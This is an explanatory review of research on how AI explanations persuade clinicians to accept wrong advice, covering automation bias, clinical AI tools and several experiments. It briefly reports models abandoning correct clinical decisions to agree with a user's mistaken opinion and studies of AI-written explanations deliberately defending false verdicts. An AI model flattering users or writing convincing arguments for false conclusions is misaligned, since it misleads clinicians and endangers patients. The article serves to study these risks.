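# Persuasive error and framing effects in AI explanations given to clinicians

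## How clinicians use language-model tools and what these tools show them

Doctors, nurses and pharmacists now ask clinical questions of AI systems that return an answer with reasons, references and sometimes an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. This support can help a clinician see why a correct answer is correct. It can also produce a persuasive error, which is a wrong or unsupported answer presented in a way that makes a clinician more likely to accept it than if the answer were given alone. Wording can also produce a framing effect, which is a change in a decision caused by describing the same facts in different words.

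### How the tools produce an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word, or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well. The model answers questions the same way, one piece at a time, and this process does not involve looking anything up. What the model has learned from textbooks and journals is spread across its internal numbers, usually with no usable record of which paper a statement came from. It can produce false sentences as fluently as true ones.

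A retrieval-augmented tool searches for sources before the model writes an answer. A search program compares the clinician's question with a stored collection of papers, guidelines or reference articles and picks out the passages that match best. The software adds those passages to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model writes the answer and includes markers that point to the passages, and the clinician sees these markers as citations. This makes invented references much less likely, though the search can still miss the relevant paper and the model can still misstate a passage it was given.

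*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (2026) separates general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from retrieval-augmented clinical tools, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The distinction has since become less clear, because in April 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for health professionals that searches medical sources and cites them. PYMNTS reported the launch in *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians* (2026), noting that the tool is free in the United States to any verified physician, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or pharmacist.

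### What appears on the screen

An explanation here means anything a tool shows to support its answer, such as written reasons, a list of alternative diagnoses, citations, highlighted regions of an image or a stated level of confidence. Products differ in which of these they offer.

OpenEvidence emphasizes its references and labels them. According to the company's announcement, *Why Was This Source Cited?*, "Highly Relevant" means that its retrieval algorithm rates the source as directly usable for the question. "Top Journal" means that the paper appeared in a journal such as *The Lancet*, and "New Research" means that it was published within the past year. Only the relevance label concerns the clinician's question, so a new paper in a prestigious journal may have little bearing on the patient. The references do seem to exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*,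 Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the sources support the claims.

UpToDate Expert AI draws only on UpToDate, a Wolters Kluwer reference work that clinicians have consulted for more than thirty years. According to the company's product page, *UpToDate Expert AI*, the tool lists any assumptions behind the answer (that the patient is not pregnant, for instance), shows the steps of clinical reasoning, and links to the sources. According to a Wolters Kluwer press release, clinicians can open all this with a single click, so they can also act on the answer without opening any of it.

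OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists clinical search with citations and, for harder questions, longer research reports that cite the medical literature. Each citation in the company's related product for hospitals gives the title, journal, authors and publication date. OpenAI says this is so that clinicians can check the source.

These descriptions come from the products' makers. They are good evidence of what the products display, but very little evidence of how the displays affect readers. When a language model gives reasons in prose, it generates them by the same word-by-word process as the answer, so a well-written argument is not an independent check on the conclusion it supports.

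### How many clinicians use them, and for what

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* is the most useful recent survey for the United States. It covers 1,692 physicians, who answered in January and early February 2026. The headline figure of 81% counts "awareness or use" and includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers; 72% reported at least one AI application in their own practice, much of it for paperwork. The more relevant figure here is the 39% who use AI for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. The figure for assistive diagnosis was 17%.

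Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed usage records from OpenEvidence rather than relying on clinicians' self-reports, and published the results in *JAMA* in October 2026. The number of clinicians active on the platform in a given month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026). Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries and diagnosis 13.9%, as TechTarget reported in *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* (2026). Clinicians with fewer than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data. The records cover only one platform and don't show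 what clinicians did with the answers.

Many of the questions clinicians ask fall outside their own field. The share was 88% for emergency physicians and 35% for oncologists and haematologists, according to Arab48's Arabic-language news report on the study, *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). The emergency figure is probably due partly to how the questions were classified, since emergency medicine draws on every other specialty. Still, people tend to look things up in the areas they know least, where they are also least able to notice a mistake.

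In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) had 12 clinicians think aloud as they worked through complex written cases. The clinicians gave the chat tool plenty of detail about the case but used it mostly to look up or confirm something. They scanned the output, took one cue that confirmed their view, and moved on. General-practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), described more careful habits. They said they form a view first and then use the model to check or challenge it. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. It is hard to know how much of this difference is real, because Rahdari and colleagues watched clinicians work through cases, while the trainees described their own behavior.

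### A consultation from question to decision

The following case is invented. A 61-year-old man with high blood pressure arrives in an emergency department at two in the morning. His chest pain began suddenly two hours ago as he lifted a suitcase, and he tells the triage nurse that it has moved between his shoulder blades. His electrocardiogram shows minor changes that fit several conditions. His troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle injury, is slightly raised.

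A physician who suspects a heart attack asks a retrieval-augmented tool whether to start anticoagulation in a 61-year-old man with hypertension, two hours of chest pain, minor ECG changes and slightly raised troponin. The physician does not mention the man's pain between the shoulder blades. The tool searches its collection using only the words in the question, so it finds papers about heart attacks.

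The first lines on the screen name a heart attack without the classic ECG pattern as the likely diagnosis, and recommend aspirin and an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. This is the bare answer. Everything that follows is explanation:

- Reasons in prose connect the man's age, blood pressure and troponin to the diagnosis.
- A short list of alternatives gives unstable angina, inflammation of the sac around the heart, and a clot in the lung.
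- Citations lead to a cardiology guideline and a recent trial, one of them with a label for a leading journal.
- A stated confidence enters through the phrase "highly consistent with", where another tool might print a percentage.
- On a second monitor, separate software has coloured a patch at the base of the left lung on the chest X-ray: a highlighted image region.

The man actually has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery leaving the heart. Like a heart attack, a dissection can raise troponin and change the electrocardiogram. An anticoagulant could make the bleeding fatal, and a CT scan of the aorta would confirm the diagnosis. A good tool might well have listed dissection even with so little detail, but in this hypothetical case the tool did not. Each sentence on the screen could still be accurate about heart attacks in general, and the guideline could recommend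 what the answer recommends for patients who are having one.

The physician can now go wrong in two ways. Giving the anticoagulant because the tool recommended it is an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. If the physician doesn't order the scan because the answer never mentioned dissection, that is an error of omission, which means missing something the tool left out. A physician can avoid one error and still make the other, for example by withholding the drug because of a recent operation but never considering dissection. Omissions are harder to catch from the screen because they leave no wrong sentence to disagree with.

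### Automation bias and anchoring

Two human tendencies, automation bias and automation complacency, make both errors more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists studied it in other automated systems long before language models existed. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, notes that it grows under time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions that hospitals buy AI tools to relieve. AHRQ distinguishes it from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, especially one that rarely fails.

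Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person considers on their later judgement. A referral letter that reads "probable heart attack" can anchor a physician as well as software can, and so can the physician's own first guess. The order of events determines which answer can become the anchor. If the physician in the example had read the tool's answer before forming any view, that answer could have become the anchor. But the physician already had a heart attack in mind, so the anchor was the physician's own, and the tool's agreement only made it harder to shift. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) builds on this point a model of good practice in which the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one item of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. At the opposite end of Sánchez's scale, the output anchors the judgement and the clinician settles disagreements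 by deferring to it. Sánchez does not claim to have observed two kinds of clinician.

The clearest demonstrations come from image reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of radiologists whose software sometimes failed to flag a cancer. When that happened, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also made fewer fixations and had shorter gazes on those cases.

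The best-known experiment on wrong advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists were told came from an AI system, though the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

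| Readers | Number | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost the same when the system's suggestion was correct. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers graded fewer than half of those images correctly. When the system suggested too high a grade, the inexperienced readers followed it further than the other two groups.

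The drop is the difference between images that carried a right suggestion and images that carried a wrong one, and neither score measures reading without suggestions. Part of the gap may therefore be help from good suggestions, with the rest being harm from bad ones. The comparison also rests on only five readers, all very experienced. The system performed poorly, erring on twelve of forty images, and it is unclear how this affected the size of the drop. Readers might grow wary of such a system, whereas AHRQ's account of complacency suggests that they would watch a more reliable one less closely and miss more of its rare mistakes.

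An AI tool can improve results overall and still lead its users into error in the cases it gets wrong, so the experiment does not show that AI support does harm on balance. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 participants, in which radiologists working with a real AI system detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

Dratsch and colleagues ran their experiment before language-model explanations reached the clinic. The radiologists saw a suggested grade and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, without written arguments, references or conversation. The experiment showed how far a suggestion with a little visual support can move trained specialists, but it did not test the effect of adding fluent reasons. Two of the remedies Dratsch proposed in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from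 the Radiological Society of North America, would give readers more explanation, by showing them the probability of each output and teaching them about the system's reasoning.

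## What a persuasive error is and why it arises

"Persuasive error" has no settled definition in research on clinical AI. The nearest established term is overreliance. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers usually define overreliance as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or letting the system make a decision when it shouldn't. For example, a doctor might accept an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms.

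A persuasive error is a wrong or unsupported answer that gains acceptance because of how it is presented. Overreliance is broader and covers every wrong answer a clinician accepts, whatever the cause. Suppose 50 of 100 clinicians accept a wrong dose when a tool shows only the dose, and 65 of a similar 100 accept it when the tool adds reasons and a reference. The presentation accounts for the extra 15 acceptances. The other 50 are also a serious problem, but the explanation did not cause them.

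### How it differs from related problems

A factual fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that was given all the symptoms of an aneurysm, an emergency, and confidently concluded that the person had a hangover. That answer is false on its own, but it becomes a persuasive error only if the text around it makes a reader more likely to believe it. A persuasive error can also occur without fabrication. In the chest-pain case, every sentence on the physician's screen could have been true.

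Automation bias is a tendency in the clinician, and an answer with no explanation is enough to trigger it. The radiologists in the mammography experiment followed wrong grades that came with no written argument. Persuasive error is whatever the presentation of an answer adds to that tendency.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user has suggested, can cause a persuasive error if the model adopts a clinician's mistaken view and then gives the clinician reasons for it. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which a made-up clinician's opinion led models to abandon about 30% of their initially correct decisions.

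A persuasive error can occur even when the developer, the hospital and the clinician all want the right answer. Deliberate deception, by contrast, requires someone who wants the reader to believe something false.

### Hard cases

Suppose a tool recommends a CT scan for the man with the torn aorta and cites a blood result that it has misread. The scan is the right decision, and the pain that has moved between his shoulder blades supports it, so this is not a persuasive error even though the explanation is faulty. If nothing in his record had suggested a problem with his aorta and the tool had recommended the scan by luck, the answer would have been unsupported. It would then be a persuasive error if the misread result made the physician more willing to accept the answer, even though the patient benefited.

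An experiment that scores only the final decision would count both versions as successes, though in either case the physician might apply the same bad reason to the next patient. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, treated errors in the advice separately from errors in the explanation.

A wrong answer with true but partial reasons is a persuasive error if those reasons make it more convincing, as they could in the chest-pain case.

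A wrong answer that the clinician would have accepted without the explanation is harder to classify. The physician in that case already suspected a heart attack. If the words "probable heart attack" would have been enough for the physician to give the anticoagulant, then the reasons and citations did not affect that decision, and the mistake was automation bias or an ordinary misdiagnosis. The explanation could still have done harm by removing a doubt that would have led the physician to order a scan. Researchers cannot observe the same physician making the same decision for the first time both with and without the reasons, so they can detect persuasive errors as a difference between groups but can rarely prove one in a single consultation.

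### The argument from equal fluency

The main argument for expecting persuasive errors runs as follows:

- A language model writes equally fluent reasons whether its answer is right or wrong.
- Clinicians take good reasons as a sign that the answer is right.
- Reasons therefore strengthen right and wrong advice alike.

The economists Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this argument mathematically in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They write θ for the true diagnosis, x for the diagnosis the model chooses and e for the explanation, and they assume that Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x). Under this assumption, the true diagnosis has no further influence on the explanation once the model has chosen a diagnosis, so a model that wrongly chooses a heart attack will still argue for one.

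Khanna and colleagues then assume that explanations are equally good on average for right and wrong advice, but they did not measure explanation quality in their experiment. The assumption doesn't follow, because explanations for right advice could be better on average even if the model can't detect when it is right. For example, a patient with textbook appendicitis has many real findings to cite, and textbook cases are also the ones a model is most likely to get right.

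In their earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues cite research in which people gave richer explanations for correct answers than for wrong ones, which helped the truth to spread. They say that AI explanations lack this difference. Danry and colleagues offer a little evidence for that. They compared the reasons that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote for true and false verdicts on statements, and found no significant difference in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. But the comparison covered only 56 explanations, which the researchers had already filtered for quality, and none of the four features measures whether an argument is good.

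Whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its answer may also matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes on the way to an answer, from an explanation written afterwards. If the steps shape the answer, a wrong answer might follow from a mistake in them that a careful reader could find. It is therefore reasonable to assume that explanations for right and wrong answers are equally fluent, but much less safe to assume that their content holds up equally well under careful reading.

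Clinicians may take good reasons as a sign of accuracy. Among colleagues this is sensible, because a doctor who can explain a diagnosis has usually thought about it. But people also respond to reasons that contain almost nothing. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one.

Some kinds of support probably make wrong AI advice more persuasive to some clinicians. In a study described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, physicians' accuracy did not fall even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians resisted wrong advice less often when it came with a supporting citation.

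One objection to the conclusion is that reasons give a clinician something to check. If a tool recommends a drug because the patient's kidneys are healthy, and the clinician knows they are failing, the explanation reveals an error that the recommendation alone would have hidden. Explanations could therefore make right advice more persuasive and wrong advice less so, even if both were equally well written.

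In the non-clinical experiments of *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Designers hope that explanations will help people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. Participants also took longer to decide when they had persuasive explanations, which suggests that they did not simply skip the text.

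### The experiment by Khanna and colleagues

Khanna and colleagues tested the argument on 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a school affiliated with Zhongnan Hospital in Wuhan, China. The researchers often call the participants physicians, but all were students. Each student worked through 15 written cases with five options each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The cases came from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had chosen the right option 73.4% of the time.

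For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among the five options, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then divided the points again. Their payment depended on how close these probabilities came to the truth, under a rule that rewards honest reporting. Better final answers also raised a donation to patients. The researchers told the students the advice was right more than 70% of the time but could be wrong.

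In a two-by-two design, students drew cards that assigned them to receive the advice with or without reasons, and as either a single recommendation or a set of probabilities, such as 70% for one diagnosis and 30% for another. The version without reasons read "AI recommends diagnosis B". The version with reasons also listed findings that fitted the diagnosis, such as pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white cell count.

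"Accuracy" in the results means the average probability that students assigned to the right option after the advice, not the share of cases they got right.

| Form of advice | Advice right, no reasons | Advice right, with reasons | Advice wrong, no reasons | Advice wrong, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
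| Both forms together | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Reasons produced a gain of 6.3 points when the advice was right (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.7) and a loss of 4.9 points when it was wrong (1.8 to 8.0). A regression that allowed for differences between students put the gain at 6.0 points and the loss at 4.4. Judging by the numbers of observations, each student saw right advice in eleven cases and wrong advice in four. If all the students worked through the same 15 cases, as seems likely, the estimate of harm depends entirely on four cases, and one unusually persuasive explanation could account for much of it.

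Wrong advice did most of its damage without any reasons attached. According to the earlier draft, students whose first diagnosis was right and who then received wrong advice began with 79.9% on the right option. This fell to 35.7% after bare advice and 21.3% after advice with reasons, so the reasons account for about a quarter of the total fall. Reasons also did the most good for students whose first diagnosis was wrong and who then received right advice. These students ended at 74.6% after bare advice and 88.4% after advice with reasons.

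Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to protect students, since a figure of 70% shows that the advice may be wrong. But adding reasons lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when the advice came as probabilities and by 3.1 points when it came as a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that a convincing explanation makes an uncertain recommendation feel settled.

The evidence for this is weak. The 3.1-point loss was not statistically significant, and the gap between the two losses is only slightly larger than its standard error. Among students who saw reasons, those who also saw probabilities still put more on the right option than those who also saw a single recommendation (11.6% against 7.3%), so reasons removed only part of the protection that probabilities gave.

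Giving reasons with the advice also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty by summing the squares of each student's five probabilities, which gives 0.2 for an even split and 1 for complete certainty. With reasons, the average rose from 0.890 to 0.922 after right advice and from 0.840 to 0.886 after wrong advice. A clinician who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order another test, though the students in this study could not order tests.

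The researchers also divided the students by ability and certainty. Able students who were unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points when wrong advice came with reasons and gained only 3.6 when right advice did. Weaker students who were sure of themselves lost 3.7 points when the advice was wrong and gained 14.9 when it was right. Reasons may override the useful doubts of able people, but this analysis was exploratory and split an already small set of wrong advice into four groups.

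### How reasons change a decision

Khanna and colleagues describe the effect of an explanation as a persuasiveness weight:

ψ = exp(λ × q)

Here q is how good the explanation seems to the reader, from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is how easily explanations sway that reader. If λ is zero, the weight is 1 and the explanation changes nothing. If λ is higher, the explanation multiplies the force of the advice whether or not the advice is right, because the formula has no term for correctness.

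A case with only two possible diagnoses shows what this does. A clinician is 75% sure of one diagnosis, which happens to be right, and the tool names the other. For a reader who follows the rules of probability:

odds on the tool's diagnosis = prior odds × a / (1 − a) × ψ

Suppose a clinician puts 75% on the right diagnosis and 25% on the tool's wrong one, so the prior odds on the tool's diagnosis are one third. If the tool is right 73% of the time, its advice multiplies those odds by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, which gives odds of 0.9. The clinician's confidence in the right diagnosis falls to about 53%, which is still high enough to leave the decision unchanged.

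The students gave advice more weight than this. Khanna and colleagues used the change in each student's probabilities to calculate how accurate a consistent reasoner would have to think the tool was to move that far. For wrong advice with reasons, this implied accuracy averaged 79.2%. An accuracy of 79.2% gives a multiplier of about 3.8, the same as adding a persuasiveness weight of 1.4 to the correct calculation. The clinician now gives the right diagnosis a probability of about 44% and switches to the wrong one. This is a harmful reversal, in which a clinician drops a correct decision for the tool's wrong one.

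Reasons cause only part of that inflation. The students treated wrong advice without reasons as though it came from a tool with 75.8% accuracy, which would lower the clinician's confidence in the right diagnosis to 49%, enough to change the decision. In a two-option case, a clinician switches whenever the accuracy they credit to the tool exceeds their confidence in their own answer. A clinician who starts at 77% would therefore keep the right diagnosis after advice without reasons but drop it after advice with reasons, and that switch is a persuasive error in the strict sense.

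Even a perfect reasoner would lose some accuracy, because advice that is usually right deserves some weight even when it is wrong. A 73% accurate tool deserves more weight with five options than with two, since its mistakes are spread over four wrong answers. A student who initially gave the right option a probability of 80% and each of the others 5% should have lowered the 80% to about 54% after wrong advice. The fall to 35.7% after bare advice was therefore partly reasonable, though how much depends on how students had divided the remaining probability among the wrong options.

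### Why the average can still improve

GPT-4o's advice was right far more often than it was wrong, so the gains from reasons outweighed the losses:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

This calculation treats a point gained and a point lost as equally important, which is often untrue in medicine. The gains come to about 4.6 points and the losses to about 1.3. If we treat points of probability as decisions, the net benefit disappears once a harmful reversal does about 3.5 times as much harm as a gained correct answer does good. Giving an anticoagulant to a man with a torn aorta could easily pass that threshold, though a choice between two similar antibiotics probably would not.

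The threshold also depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool were right 90% of the time and the two effects stayed the same size, a harmful reversal would have to do nearly twelve times as much harm as a gained answer does good. But clinicians might trust such a tool more and check it less, which would increase the loss from each wrong answer.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Khanna and colleagues also found harm when the advice was wrong, but the lack of a significant improvement here conflicts with the gain they report. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because a trial of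 this size could easily miss a gain of a few points, and novices may benefit less from a correct explanation than students with years of clinical training.

Khanna and colleagues also estimate the dollar value of their results, but these estimates deserve little weight. They value explanations for everyone at $1.82 billion a year, by multiplying the 3.3-point gain by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses and $11,000 per diagnostic error. The product is actually about $181.5 billion, a hundred times as much. The calculation also treats a shift in students' stated probabilities as a count of errors avoided in hospitals.

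They prefer showing explanations only to less able clinicians, a policy they value at $2.59 billion. That estimate uses the 4.7-point gain among the half of students who would receive explanations. Averaged over all students, the gain would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from showing explanations to everyone. The experiment is useful evidence that explanations can both help and harm the same group of people, but it does not establish who should see them.

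### What intent adds

Danry and colleagues studied explanations written to defend a false verdict. Their non-clinical experiment had 589 participants in the United States, and its main results concern news headlines. Participants rated how true each statement seemed on a scale from 1 to 5, received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a true-or-false label, while others saw the label followed by GPT-3's reasons. The feedback was honest for some statements and deceptive for others.

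A false label by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. As with the medical students, the answer alone caused most of the harm, and the reasons added to it.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The experiment can't show that intent to deceive makes an argument more persuasive. To get a deceptive explanation, the researchers gave GPT-3 a false headline and had it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because…", or did the reverse with a true headline. A model that had misjudged the headline would have had the same sentence to complete. Ratings may also have changed more because deceptive feedback more often contradicted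 what people already believed, which left more room for change.

A deliberate deceiver can choose which falsehoods to defend and keep only the best arguments for them. Danry and colleagues did some of this selection when they had GPT-3 write several explanations for each headline, ranked them, and kept those that scored well. Someone who deliberately steered a clinical tool could do the same for a particular drug or diagnosis. Accidental errors don't go through this selection, although they can turn up in any answer.

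Participants who scored well on a test of resisting tempting first answers were no less affected by the deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more. Deceptive reasons for false headlines were less convincing when the conclusion did not follow from them, which suggests that some readers were checking the argument. Checking the logic would not have helped the physician with the chest-pain patient, because the facts on the screen supported a heart attack well enough and the fact that mattered was missing.

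## Experiments that compare explained with unexplained advice

Researchers test whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice by giving comparable clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation, then comparing their responses when the advice is wrong. Khanna and colleagues found that, among medical students, explanations made wrong advice more damaging. Of the researchers who ran similar comparisons with hospital clinicians, primary care physicians and radiologists, some found the same harm, some found none, and one group concluded that explanations help specialists catch errors.

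### Heat maps

Before language models reached the clinic, image-reading software usually provided heat maps as explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heat maps would help clinicians recognize a badly flawed model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease was to be the cause.

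Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could reveal the bias by highlighting a part of the image unrelated to the disease.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised this by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. Advice from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. This advantage of about two points with heat maps could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment doesn't show that heat maps help clinicians catch bad advice, though a modest benefit remains possible.

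*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how those parts were interpreted. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the lower lung still has to work out whether the software classified it as fluid, infection or the edge of the heart.

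### Written reasons and the people they mislead

*Fool Me Once?* found that written reasons made wrong AI advice harder to reject. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each read 80 images: 20 with advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

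Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, and judged separately whether the advice was right.

Accuracy over all 80 images did not differ significantly among the four formats. When the advice was wrong, participants scored 6.2 points lower with written reasons than with heat maps, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. When the advice was wrong but the written reasons were mostly accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. This was the clearest harm from adding an explanation, and it is a persuasive error in the strict sense.

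Participants also scored 6.6 points higher with written reasons than with heat maps when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, because faulty sentences deterred them less from following the advice than faulty heat maps did. Both results suggest that participants were more willing to accept written reasons without checking them.

The combination of a heat map and written reasons worked best, but only when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. In those cases, participants scored 7.1 points higher with both than with written reasons alone, perhaps because they could check the written reasons against the heat map. This is evidence that an explanation can help a clinician tell good advice from bad. The finding is hard to apply, though, because a developer cannot ensure that the explanation is poor whenever the advice is wrong.

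The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes the findings more credible. But several of the differences were barely significant even before correcting for the number of tests. The written reasons came from a small model trained on radiology reports, and it probably wrote less persuasively than a current chatbot would.

Participants' own opinions would not have revealed the problem. More than three-quarters ranked written reasons first or second among the four formats. On average, participants also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of sepsis treatment, found no correlation between how useful doctors rated explanations and how far they followed the advice.

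Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar pattern among 623 people with no medical training. Each participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Xu and colleagues compared a prediction given with only a confidence figure to three kinds of explanation: a heat map, a set of similar images, and reasons written by a language model.

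| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging its advice.

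Language-model reasons still gave the largest average gain in accuracy, 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference was not significant. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, reasons would raise average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

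The way Xu and colleagues produced the reasons probably increased the harm. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis. They then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and told it to list the reasons for that diagnosis, including only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V therefore gave reasons for whatever diagnosis it received and had little opportunity to express doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have made its tone more confident.

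In one case the classifier misclassified an abnormal but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V generated the supporting explanation "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole may well have been lopsided, but a lay reader would be unlikely to know that benign moles of this kind often are.

### Whether physicians resist wrong advice

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy held steady when the AI's advice was wrong. The physicians' task was much harder than the lay people's. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with an auto-complete list of 445 diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

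Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with a bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with reasons generated by a language model (17.7 points). Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point gap between the bare prediction and the language-model reasons was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for reasons to a 4.4-point advantage.

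On images where the advice was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed in any of the four formats, and Xu and colleagues call them resilient. But their accuracy on those images was already very low, so it had little room to fall. Each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions, and those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were split among the four formats. If they initially got 11.5% of those images right, each format had fewer than ten correct answers that wrong advice could overturn.

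Accuracy also misses some cases in which a physician follows wrong advice, which is one of the most important effects to measure here. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, the AI calls it psoriasis, and it is really a lymphoma of the skin. If the physician switches to psoriasis, the accuracy score is zero both before and after the advice.

Xu, quoted by Zewe, explains the physicians' result by saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training. This may be true of clinicians working in their own field, but it fits this experiment poorly, because the diagnosis the physicians had in mind was wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

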